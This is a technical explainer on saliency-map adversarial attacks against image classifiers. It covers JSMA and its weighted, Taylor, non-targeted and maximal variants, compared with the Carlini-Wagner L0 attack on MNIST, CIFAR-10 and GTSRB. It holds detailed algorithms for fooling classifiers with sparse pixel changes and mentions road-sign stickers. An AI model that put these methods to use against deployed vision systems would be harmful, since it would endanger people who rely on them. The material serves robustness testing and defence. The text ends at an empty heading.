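# Defending classifiers with saliency-map attacks: adversarial training and white-box and black-box testing

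## Classifiers, sparse changes and what an attacker knows

A saliency-map attack makes a classifier give a wrong answer by changing only a few of the numbers in its input. The attacker uses the classifier's derivatives to find the numbers that most influence the answer, and changes those. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first such attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). In the paper, JSMA altered a small share of the pixels in images of handwritten digits until a neural network classified each digit as a different one that the attacker had chosen.

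Defenders have good reasons to build such attacks themselves. They can add adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that the classifier mislabels them) to the training set with their correct labels, which may make the next model harder to fool. Attacks also show where a classifier is weak, since some inputs are mislabelled after a handful of changes while others withstand more. And attacks are the usual way to test a defence, because it is hard to prove that no small change will fool a large network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a proof as giving a lower bound on robustness and an attack as giving an upper bound. If an attack fools the network with a change of a certain size, the network is no more robust than that. A tester learns little from a failed attack, because a better one might have worked.

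### From an image to a label

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, in colour at 32×32 pixels, divided into ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has photographs of road signs in 43 classes.

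The GTSRB photographs range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, so researchers resize them, but not always to the same size. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) resizes them to 32×32, whereas *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) resizes them to 224×224. Twenty altered pixels are about 2% of the smaller image and 0.04% of the larger one, which makes GTSRB results hard to compare across papers.

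A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, called features, usually between 0 and 1. An MNIST image has 784 features, one per pixel. The network passes them through its layers and computes one raw score per class. These scores, called logits and written Z, can be any real number, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label.

A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, written F:

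Fⱼ = exp(Zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zₖ)

Every F lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. For three classes with logits 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the top logit falls from 4 to 3, the top probability drops to 0.67. If the logits are 14, 2 and 1 instead, the top probability is 0.99999, and lowering the top logit by one reduces it only to 0.99998. This matters for any attack that uses derivatives, because a very confident classifier's probabilities can barely change while its logits are still changing.

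### The Jacobian

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each input feature. The entry in row j and column i is ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which output j changes as feature i increases. For an MNIST classifier, the table has 10 rows and 784 columns, which gives 7,840 entries. For CIFAR-10, it has 30,720 entries. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the class's output, and a negative entry means that the increase lowers the output. The entries are calculated for one particular input, so they change when the image changes.

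Papernot and colleagues call this table the forward derivative to distinguish it from the gradients used in training, which are derivatives of a cost function with respect to the network's weights. The forward derivative is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, with the weights fixed. To compute it, the attacker differentiates the first hidden layer with respect to the features, then uses the chain rule to get each later layer's derivative from that of the layer before. This requires only that the network has no loops and that its activation functions are differentiable.

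One can build the table from the logits instead, with entries ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ. The two versions are related by

∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ · (∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ)

so the derivative of a class's probability shrinks towards zero when that probability is itself close to 0, and also when it is close to 1. Because probabilities always sum to 1, each column of the probability table adds up to zero: whatever one class gains, the others lose. The logits obey no such rule. A feature can push all ten of them up at once.

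The 2015 paper illustrates the idea with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Papernot and colleagues trained it to compute the logical AND of its inputs after rounding them. Given (1, 0.37), the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to 0. Given (1, 0.43), it outputs 0.95, which rounds to 1. Both inputs round to (1, 0), so the correct answer is 0 each time, but raising the second input by 0.06 makes the network wrong. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input spikes in this region and is close to zero wherever either input is near 0. An attacker can therefore use the derivative to find where a small change will alter the output and where it will have little effect.

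A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but sparse attacks often move a pixel all the way from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound, set by the classifier's local curvature, on the error in the predicted effect of changing one pixel. On a strongly curved classifier, the Jacobian may therefore point to the wrong pixels. This problem also arises in the tests of modern defences.

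### What counts as an adversarial example

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies saliency-map attacks as evasion attacks, in which the attacker modifies an input to a trained model. In poisoning, the other major family, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

Here, x is the original input and x* is the altered one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives x* a specific wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x* any wrong label. For example, a non-targeted attack may be enough for someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, but someone who wants the car to read the sign as "speed limit 100" needs a targeted attack.

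Papernot and colleagues divide the attacker's goals more finely, into four. The mildest is to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the label. The second is to cause misclassification into any other class, which is the non-targeted case. The third is to build an input, possibly from nothing, that the network assigns to a chosen class, such as a pattern of noise that it classifies as a television. The fourth is the usual targeted attack, in which the attacker has to start from a given image of something else and make the network assign it to the chosen class.

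Measured success rates depend heavily on whether an attack is targeted or non-targeted. A ten-class problem has nine wrong classes, so a targeted test normally makes nine attempts per image. If exactly one attempt succeeds for each image, the targeted success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) is 11%, yet a non-targeted attacker who tried every class could fool the classifier every time. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported separate figures for each attack on the easiest wrong class, a randomly chosen wrong class and the hardest wrong class.

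If a classifier labels 80% of test images correctly, a non-targeted attack doesn't need to change the other 20%, which are already mislabeled. Combey and colleagues leave such images out of their targeted tests and attack only those that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy counts mislabeled images as errors, because it is the share of all test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that no attack in the test causes it to mislabel.

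### How small is a small change?

There are three common ways to measure how slight the change from x to x* is. The L0 count is the number of features that differ, regardless of how much each one differs. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between x and x*, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute difference in any single feature.

A change to an image can be small by one measure and large by another. Turning 20 black pixels of an MNIST digit fully white gives an L0 count of 20, an L2 distance of about 4.5 and an L∞ distance of 1, the maximum. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1, if they all have room, gives an L0 count of 784, also the maximum, but an L2 distance of only 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. A defence against faint changes to every pixel may therefore not help against drastic changes to a few.

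Saliency-map attacks keep the L0 count low, so researchers call them sparse. Similar changes occur physically. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on road signs, and Combey and colleagues cite raindrops that catch the sun on a stop sign. People can usually see a sparse change, such as a white dot on a black background, but it matters more whether they still read the image correctly. Papernot and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants gave the right digit for 95.3% of untouched MNIST images and for about 90% of images with up to 14.29% of the pixels altered. Beyond that threshold, the figure fell to 71%.

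The L0 count is also awkward to work with mathematically. If two alterations each change 20 pixels and have no pixel in common, their average changes 40 pixels and exceeds a budget of 20 that both originals met. Under L2 or L∞, the average of two permitted changes is always permitted, and the standard gradient methods rely on that property.

### Pixels or colour components

The L0 count is also ambiguous on colour images, because it can count either pixels or colour components. A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 components. Papernot and colleagues did not have to choose between the two in their experiments, because a grey MNIST pixel is a single number. Researchers who later used CIFAR-10 had to choose, and they did not all choose the same count.

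Carlini and Wagner count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. They note that JSMA counts each colour value separately, which they do not find a meaningful model of an attacker, but they run the comparison both ways to be fair to JSMA. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also counts pixels, as do Zhong and Liu, whose main budget on CIFAR-10 is 20 pixels. In contrast, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, let every attack in their comparison alter all 3,072 values independently. Combey and colleagues also define their budget as a share of components, although their text sometimes refers to pixels.

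The 3.7% budget that Combey and colleagues set on CIFAR-10 can't be compared directly with a budget of 20 pixels out of 1,024, or about 2%, because the first counts colour components and the second counts pixels. At two components a round, 3.7% of 3,072 components allows 56 rounds of the attack, or 112 components, which could sit in as few as 38 pixels or be scattered over 112. A budget of 20 pixels lets the attacker alter up to 60 components. Converting exactly between the two requires looking at the altered images, so an L0 figure for a colour image means little unless one knows the unit.

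### What the attacker knows

How well an attack works also depends on what the attacker knows. The 2015 paper describes five kinds of attacker, loosely ordered from strongest to weakest. The last column gives the modern name for each.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it | Modern name |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training data | Study the data, repeat the training and simulate the network in full | White-box |
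| Architecture and parameters | Run a copy of the network and compute its Jacobian | White-box |
| Training data only (a similar dataset, without the network) | Train a different network on the data and attack that one | Black-box |
| An oracle | Submit chosen inputs and see the outputs, perhaps only a limited number of times | Black-box |
| Samples only | Collect pairs of inputs and outputs without choosing the inputs | Black-box |

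Papernot and colleagues call the second level of attacker knowledge "network architecture". They include the weights and biases in this term, though a reader today would take it to mean only the number and type of layers. JSMA belongs at this level because it needs the trained parameters but none of the training data.

The modern terms, white-box and black-box, are coarser than the ladder, and authors define them slightly differently. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, while for Carlini and Wagner the architecture and all the parameters are enough. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attacker as someone who can only observe the model's outputs. That description fits the oracle attacker better than the attacker with a similar dataset, who may never have seen an output. Saliency-map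 attacks use the Jacobian, which only attackers on the top two rungs can compute for the target model. The others have to do without it, or train a substitute model that imitates the target, compute the substitute's Jacobian and hope that the resulting examples also fool the target.

Black-box access also varies a lot. In the experiments of Combey and colleagues, the oracle returns only a class label, and they limit the number of queries, reasoning that a real attacker would want to avoid suspicion. Zhong and Liu's black-box test uses Sparse-RS, a random-search attack that makes thousands of queries per image. It keeps a change only if it lowers a loss computed from the classifier's scores, so it needs those scores, not just the label.

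Defenders who test their own model already have its parameters, so they can run the attack with full white-box access. Cinà and colleagues recommend testing this way as a worst case. Carlini and Wagner consider it realistic as well as cautious to assume that an attacker has full access, because one with only black-box access can train a substitute model and use it to craft attacks that transfer to the original.

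## How a targeted saliency-map attack chooses features

An attacker with full access to an MNIST classifier can compute its Jacobian, which contains 7,840 derivatives. To choose which pixels to change, JSMA condenses these derivatives into a score. It changes the highest-scoring pixels and then computes the Jacobian again for the altered image.

### One round at a time

Before the attack starts, the attacker picks an image, a target class t, a step size θ and a sparse budget, which is the largest share of features that the attack may change. The search domain (the set of features still open to change) begins with every feature in the image. In the version that Papernot and colleagues ran on MNIST, each round goes as follows:

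1. Compute the Jacobian at the current, partly altered image.
2. Score every pair of features in the search domain.
3. Add θ to both features of the pair with the highest score.
4. Remove either feature from the search domain if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Classify the new image, and stop if the label is t.

The attack fails if the rounds run out or the search domain empties before the label becomes t. Each round changes two features, so a limit of Υ percent of an image's M features allows ⌊M · Υ / 200⌋ rounds. For an image with 784 pixels and a limit of 14.5%, the attack has 56 rounds and can alter at most 112 pixels.

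Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1 after finding that smaller steps altered more pixels. A step of +1 turns a chosen pixel fully white, whatever its original value, and the pixel then leaves the search domain. This keeps the search short, but the attack can't undo a choice, so a pixel stays white even if it later becomes useless. Smaller steps make fainter marks. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) observed that digits altered with θ below 1 were closer to the originals in L2 distance and looked more like them.

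### The score and its two conditions

For a single feature i, the score depends on two sums taken from column i of the Jacobian:

αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = Σₖ≠ₜ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

αᵢ is the rate at which the target class's logit rises as feature i increases, and βᵢ is the combined rate for all the other classes. The feature's score is αᵢ · |βᵢ| if αᵢ is positive and βᵢ is negative, and zero otherwise.

The sign conditions rule out pixels that could work against the attack. If α is negative, brightening the pixel lowers the target class's output. If β is positive, brightening it raises the combined output of the other classes, which may rise faster than the target's. The product favours features that both raise the target and lower the other classes. A feature that raises the target strongly but does not change the other classes' combined output has a β of zero, so its score is also zero.

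An attacker can also darken pixels by setting θ = −1. The conditions then swap signs, because lowering a feature helps the attack when α is negative and β is positive.

Few single pixels meet both conditions in practice, so the attack scores pairs. Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels. The first has a target derivative of 5 but narrowly fails the second condition because its derivatives for the other classes sum to 0.1. The second has a sum of −6 for the other classes but fails the first condition because its target derivative is −0.5. Each scores zero alone. Together, they have α = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and β = 0.1 − 6 = −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions and scores 26.55.

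Each pixel in a pair compensates for the other's small flaw. Larger groups would allow more compensation, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 possible pairs and about 80 million triples.

### Why logits, and does it matter?

The formulas in the 2015 paper use F, the network's output, but in the experiments Papernot and colleagues took derivatives of the logits. They argued that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. They reported better results with logits but gave no numbers.

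There is also an algebraic reason. Suppose the attacker computes the score from probabilities instead. Since every column of the probability table adds up to zero,

Σₖ≠ₜ ∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ = −∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

Because β is always −α, β is negative whenever α is positive, so the second condition is redundant. The score α · |β| becomes (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ)², the square of the target's derivative.

The same holds for pairs. A pair's score is now the square of the sum of its two features' derivatives, provided that sum is positive. The two features with the largest derivatives always give the largest sum, so the attacker can find the best pair by sorting the features once instead of searching through pairs. The two-pixel example could not arise here, because if a pixel had a target derivative of 5, its derivatives for the other classes would sum to exactly −5.

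On logits, α and β can vary independently, so the second condition and the pair search both affect which features are chosen. Logits also change more steadily than probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tracked the target's logit along a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 to its adversarial version. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve along the same line, flat at first and then steep.

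None of this proves that using a logit score leads to better pixel choices, and the experimental results conflict. Carlini and Wagner tested both forms of JSMA, as did Wiyatno and Xu. The table gives the average L0 count of the successful examples.

| Test | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target (Carlini and Wagner) | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, easiest target (Wiyatno and Xu) | 52.0 | 17.9 |
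| MNIST, random target (Carlini and Wagner) | 56 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target (Carlini and Wagner) | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target (Wiyatno and Xu) | 42.2 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, random target (Carlini and Wagner) | 58 | 110 |

On MNIST, the probability form needed fewer changes than the logit form in every test, and about a third as many in Wiyatno and Xu's. On CIFAR-10, the two pairs of researchers got opposite results. This may be partly because their networks differed, since the derivatives of the probabilities shrink as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. The logit form has a clear advantage when a classifier's probabilities are so extreme that their derivatives nearly vanish, as happens with some defences, but it is not consistently better on undefended classifiers.

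### WJSMA: rivals that no longer matter

The logit score also has a weakness, which Combey and colleagues set out to fix. β gives every rival class equal weight, but an attacker who wants class 2 only has to raise it above whichever class currently scores highest. Lowering a class whose probability is already near zero doesn't help, yet a steep fall in that class's logit can dominate the sum.

To see which derivatives do matter, take the formula that links the derivative of a probability to those of the logits, and divide both sides by Fₜ. The left side becomes the derivative of log Fₜ:

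∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

The second sum includes the target itself. Moving the target's term out of it leaves

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

So a rival's logit affects the target's probability in proportion to the rival's own probability Fₖ. Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) puts these weights into the score. It leaves α as it was and replaces β with

βᵢ = Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

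The sign conditions, the product and the search over pairs all stay the same.

Combey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that gives the probabilities F = (0.5, 0.49, 0.01, 0), where the last value is a rounded one, since a softmax never outputs exactly zero. The target is class 2, just behind class 1. Now imagine three pixels, a, b and c, with the following logit derivatives for the four classes:

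| Pixel | Logit derivatives | JSMA score | WJSMA score | Derivative of log F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1.51 |
| b | (0, 1, 0, −5) | 5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| c | (3, 1, 0, −5) | 2 | 0 | −0.99 |

Pixels a and b raise the target class's logit equally. Pixel a also lowers class 1, with a derivative of −2, and pixel b lowers class 4, with a derivative of −5. JSMA adds up the non-target derivatives without weights, so it scores a as 2 and b as 5 and picks b. WJSMA weights each derivative by the class's current probability, which is 0.5 for class 1 and 0 for class 4. The scores become 1 for a and 0 for b, so it picks a.

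The last column shows that pixel a is the better choice. For a, the derivative of log F₂ is 0.51 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.51. For b, the second term is zero, so the derivative is only 0.51. If the derivatives stayed constant, class 2 would overtake class 1 after an increase of about 0.007 in pixel a or about 0.02 in pixel b.

JSMA fails more seriously on pixel c. Brightening c raises class 1 three times as fast as the target, which makes the target less probable. JSMA still gives c the same score as a, because class 4 falls steeply. In WJSMA, c fails the second condition because its weighted sum, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, is positive. In general, a small enough step in a feature that passes both WJSMA conditions always raises the target's probability. JSMA's conditions on logits don't guarantee this.

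WJSMA is still a rule of thumb. Pixel b would help the attacker a little, with a derivative of 0.51, yet its score is zero because the product needs both parts. Ranking features directly by the derivative of log Fₜ would avoid this. JSMA on probabilities already produces the same ranking, because the derivative of Fₜ is Fₜ times the derivative of log Fₜ, and Fₜ is the same for every feature. This may be why the probability form did so well in Wiyatno and Xu's tests. Combey and colleagues define JSMA on logits and don't list the probability form separately in their targeted comparison, so the comparison doesn't show how much of WJSMA's advantage would remain against that version.

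### TJSMA: how far a pixel can still move

A derivative is a rate, so the effect of changing a pixel also depends on how much the pixel changes. With θ = 1, a black pixel rises by 1, but a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum. Both changes use the same amount of the budget.

Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) takes this into account. If θ_max is the highest value a feature can have, then the room it has left is θ_max − xᵢ, and the first-order Taylor estimate of the gain from pushing it all the way up is

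(θ_max − xᵢ) · ∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ

Combey and colleagues carry the factor into both parts of the WJSMA score:

αᵢ = (θ_max − xᵢ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = (θ_max − xᵢ) Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

For a pair, the attack multiplies each feature's derivatives by that feature's own room before adding them up.

Because the factor appears in both α and β, a single feature's score contains the factor squared, a heavier penalty than the Taylor estimate implies. If pixel a in the example had a value of 0.9, its score would fall from 1 to 0.01. A pixel with a value of 0.5 and a WJSMA score of 0.05 would then rank higher, with a score of 0.0125. On MNIST the factor is 1 for the black background pixels, so TJSMA and WJSMA differ only in how they treat the grey and white pixels, most of which belong to the digit.

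### How often the attacks succeed

Papernot and colleagues first tried JSMA on ten MNIST digits, one per class, with no limit on the number of changes. The attack got every digit misclassified as each of the nine others. They then attacked 30,000 images, 10,000 each from the training, validation and test sets, and aimed each image at all nine wrong classes, which made 270,000 attempts. When the attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, 97.10% of the attempts succeeded. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

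Raising the budget above 14.5% barely increased the success rate. The rate was 97.05% on both the images used to train the network and the test images. Each example took less than a second to make.

Darkening worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts with θ = −1. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise anything. It may also matter that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves the attacker few pixels to darken. Darkening did better in Wiyatno and Xu's tests, which counted only the easiest target for each image and set no budget. On MNIST classifiers without an effective defence, their darkening attack on probabilities always succeeded, changing an average of 16.9 pixels, compared with 17.9 for brightening.

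Combey and colleagues compared JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA on networks trained in the ordinary way. They kept the 14.5% budget for MNIST and used 3.7% for CIFAR-10, each of which allows 56 rounds. They attacked each correctly labelled image nine times. They took the CIFAR-10 training images from the first 10,000 in the training set.

| Images | Measure | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training | Success rate | 87.68% | 97.14% | 98.66% |
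| | Average features changed | 44.34 | 37.86 | 35.22 |
| MNIST, test | Success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| | Average features changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10, training | Success rate | 86.17% | 95.91% | 97.40% |
| | Average features changed | 47 | 38.54 | 36.86 |
| CIFAR-10, test | Success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| | Average features changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

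On the MNIST test images, JSMA failed about once in eight attempts and TJSMA about once in 76. Most of the improvement came from the probability weights, and the Taylor factor raised the success rate by another 1.7 percentage points on MNIST and 2.0 on CIFAR-10. The average number of features changed covers only successful attempts. TJSMA's average therefore includes many hard cases that JSMA never solved, so the table probably understates its advantage on this measure.

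These are averages, and the attack that does better on average doesn't do better on every image. WJSMA often needed fewer rounds than TJSMA, and JSMA sometimes beat both. But on average, the weighted attacks changed fewer than 10 extra components when JSMA did best, while JSMA changed more than 17 extra when WJSMA or TJSMA did best.

JSMA's success rate on MNIST was 87%, well below the 97% reported in 2015, although the budget was the same and both networks followed the LeNet design. Combey and colleagues attribute the drop to their network being better. But its test accuracy was only slightly higher, at 99.49% against 99.41% for the 2015 network. The gap was larger on the training set, at 99.98% against 98.93%.

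Combey and colleagues also trained a second, slightly less accurate network and attacked the first 1,000 test images. JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time, and WJSMA and TJSMA more than 99.5%. Weighting therefore raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points on this network, compared with about 10 on the first. The researchers acknowledge that they preferred to report the first network partly because it made their attacks look better. Both variants beat JSMA on both networks, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the classifier.

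The weighted attacks also save time, mainly because they need fewer rounds. The extra multiplications in each round add almost no time. When Combey and colleagues attacked 1,000 MNIST test images one at a time, JSMA took 3,964 seconds, WJSMA 3,092 and TJSMA 2,797. In batches of 1,000, all three took about 250 seconds, because a batch runs until its slowest example has finished.

### An attack that removes pixels instead of adding them

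JSMA can have a high success rate without finding the smallest possible change. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction and usually alters far fewer pixels. It starts by letting every pixel change and uses an L2 attack, which looks for the smallest change in straight-line distance, to find an adversarial example. It then estimates how much each pixel contributes by multiplying the size of its change by the derivative of the attack's objective at the altered image. It resets the lowest-contributing pixel to its original value and keeps it there. The L2 attack then runs again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and the process repeats until the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example.

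The objective in this attack is also more direct than the JSMA score. It measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit among the other classes, so classes with logits far below the highest have no influence. The attack can also give each remaining pixel any value and adjust it in later rounds, whereas JSMA with θ = 1 can only set pixels to full white.

In Carlini and Wagner's tests, their attack succeeded every time. For a randomly chosen target, it changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST, while the two forms of JSMA changed 45 and 56. For the hardest target, the averages were 33 for the new attack and 100 and 180 for JSMA. JSMA had no limit on how many pixels it could change in these tests and nearly always succeeded, so the attacks differed mainly in the number of pixels changed.

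Combey and colleagues repeated the comparison on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images that their network classified correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed 24.97 features on average. The paper reports 1,000 adversarial images, but 100 images with nine targets each make 900 attempts, and 99.89% is consistent with 899 successes out of 900. TJSMA succeeded 96.96% of the time and changed 37.45 features, but the figures are only roughly comparable because it was tested on a much larger set of images and with a fixed budget. Still, the Carlini-Wagner attack clearly changes fewer features, and TJSMA closed only part of the gap.

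The Carlini-Wagner attack was at least 54 times slower than WJSMA and TJSMA. It took about an hour and a half on a graphics processor to make the nine examples for one image, while WJSMA and TJSMA took 100 seconds, or 25 in batches. At those speeds, attacking all 8,381 correctly labelled test images on one processor would take about 17 months with the Carlini-Wagner attack and about ten days with TJSMA without batches.

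The factor of 54 depends on both the code and the method. Carlini and Wagner found their attack only 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA after they made the public implementation of JSMA 50 times faster. Either way, a defender who wants to know the fewest pixels that can fool a classifier should prefer the slower attack. JSMA and its variants suit tasks that need many examples and where changing a dozen unnecessary pixels does little harm.

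### How far a derivative can be trusted

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds how far a derivative can mispredict a full step and also reports measurements on CIFAR-10. The test completely changed one more pixel in images that a sparse attack had already partly altered. It then compared the predicted and actual effects on the classifier's margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest rival logit. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine models from RobustBench, a public collection of defended classifiers, and −0.09 on an undefended model.

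That test measured non-targeted progress partway through a different attack, so the figures don't transfer directly to JSMA. They do suggest why an attack that accepts every step based only on its derivatives might waste changes on pixels that don't help. JSMA recomputes its derivatives each round, which limits this waste, but it never checks whether the last change helped.

The derivatives were more useful for deciding how to change a pixel than for choosing which pixel to change. A colour pixel has eight extreme values, because each of its three components can be 0 or 1, so a random guess finds the best one 12.5% of the time. On the same nine models, the signs of the derivatives pointed to the best value in 26% to 36% of cases. JSMA makes little use of this information, because the attacker fixes one direction of change for the whole attack.

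### Why the pair search breaks down on large images

JSMA searches every pair of features in each round, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour components and about 4.7 million pairs, 15 times as many as MNIST images. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), which presents a tool for visualising attacks, calls this search JSMA's key disadvantage and offers a faster version that approximates the search with comparable accuracy.

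Searching every pair of features is impractical on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner used a network that takes images of 299×299 pixels, or 268,203 colour components. These form about 36 billion pairs, or roughly 2³⁶ counting each pair in both orders. A table of scores for all the ordered pairs, at four bytes each, would take up almost 290 gigabytes, and JSMA would need a new one every round. When Carlini and Wagner left out the pair search, JSMA's success rate dropped so sharply that they recorded the attack as always failing on ImageNet. Their own L0 attack, which doesn't use pairs, succeeded on every ImageNet image they tried.

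WJSMA and TJSMA have the same problem because they use the same search with a different score. Combey and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their attacks only for small images such as those in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. JSMA on probabilities avoids the problem because sorting the target's derivatives finds the best pair without any search. An attacker could run that version on a large image by computing only one row of the Jacobian per round, though it would still stall wherever the target's probability is too close to zero to have a usable derivative.

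## Attacks that need no target class

A full targeted test of one image takes nine runs on MNIST and 42 on GTSRB. Often a defender only wants to know whether changing a few pixels can produce any wrong label. Wiyatno and Xu adapted JSMA to test this with two attacks, non-targeted JSMA (NT-JSMA) and maximal JSMA (M-JSMA).

### Reversing the score

NT-JSMA lowers the true class instead of raising a target. It computes the same two sums as JSMA, but for the true class, written s here:

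αᵢ = ∂Zₛ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = Σₖ≠ₛ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

The sign conditions are the reverse of JSMA's. The attack brightens a feature only if α is negative and β is positive, so that the true class's output falls and the total output of the other classes rises. The score is then |αᵢ| · βᵢ. It darkens a feature only if α is positive and β is negative. The attack searches over pairs in the same way as JSMA.

NT-JSMA has a looser stopping rule than JSMA because it stops as soon as the label is no longer s, even if the label isn't t. If the classifier starts labeling an image of a 4 as a 9, NT-JSMA has succeeded, while JSMA with target 7 continues.

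When the attack uses probabilities instead of logits, the score again reduces to the square of a single derivative, that of the true class's probability, so the attack needs only one row of the Jacobian. If the classifier is so confident that this derivative rounds to zero for every input feature, all the scores are zero and the attack cannot rank the features.

### Searching every class and both directions

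NT-JSMA still requires the attacker to decide beforehand whether to brighten or darken, but M-JSMA removes that choice too. In each round it computes α and β for every pair of features and every class, including the true one. A pair qualifies for a class if α and β have opposite signs, and its score is −α · β. The attack chooses the pair and class with the highest score. If the chosen class is a wrong one, the attack moves the pair in the direction that raises that class's output. If it is the true class, the attack moves the pair in the direction that lowers it. The chosen class can change from round to round, and the attack stops when the classifier gives any wrong label.

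Suppose there are three classes: the true class, A and B. One pixel has probability derivatives of −1, +3 and −2, and another has −2, +1 and +1. NT-JSMA uses only the true class's derivative, so it scores the first pixel 1 and the second 4. M-JSMA picks the first pixel, scoring it 9 because brightening it raises A's probability so steeply. This is a good choice only if A's probability is already close to the true class's, which the score doesn't take into account.

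Because M-JSMA chooses the direction again in each round, it could brighten a pixel in one round, darken it in the next and never finish. A history vector prevents this by recording the direction of each feature's last change. If a new change reverses the last one, the attack makes it and then removes the feature from the search domain, so no feature can reverse direction more than once. The vector matters only for step sizes below 1, because with a step size of 1 every chosen pixel goes straight to 0 or 1 and leaves the domain anyway.

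Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, found a way to choose the direction with less computation. Their score is zero if the true class's α and β have the same sign, and |α| · β otherwise. The size of the score ranks the features and its sign gives the direction of change, so the attack can increase some features and decrease others without M-JSMA's search over classes.

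### The weighted and Taylor versions

When NT-JSMA uses logits, it shares JSMA's weakness of counting every rival class equally. Combey and colleagues apply the same remedy in NT-WJSMA, which weights each rival's derivative in β by that rival's current probability.

The classifier in the WJSMA example assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 and 0 to four classes, and here the first class is the true one. Pixel a has logit derivatives of (−1, 2, 0, 0), and pixel b has (−1, 0, 0, 5). NT-JSMA scores a as 2 and b as 5, so it picks b, which mainly raises the logit of a class with probability zero. NT-WJSMA scores a as 0.98 and b as 0, so it picks a. Brightening a closes the gap between the logits of the two leading classes three times as fast as brightening b.

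NT-TJSMA also multiplies each derivative by the feature's distance from its maximum, θ_max − xᵢ, as TJSMA does. M-WJSMA adds the probability weights to M-JSMA. It sets every chosen feature to its lowest or highest value, so it needs no history vector. As written, the algorithm also excludes every feature that starts at either extreme. This probably matters little for photographs of road signs, but on MNIST it would exclude the whole black background.

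The remaining combination, M-TJSMA, appears in the paper as an algorithm but not in the experiments. The weighted score is the same for brightening and darkening, so M-WJSMA only has to look for the highest value in one case and the lowest in the other. The Taylor factor depends on the direction, because a feature being decreased has room xᵢ − θ_min, so M-TJSMA needs separate scores for the two directions. Combey and colleagues left it out of the experiments because they wanted to keep the paper and code simple and were satisfied with M-WJSMA, not because M-TJSMA had performed badly.

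### One run against the best of nine

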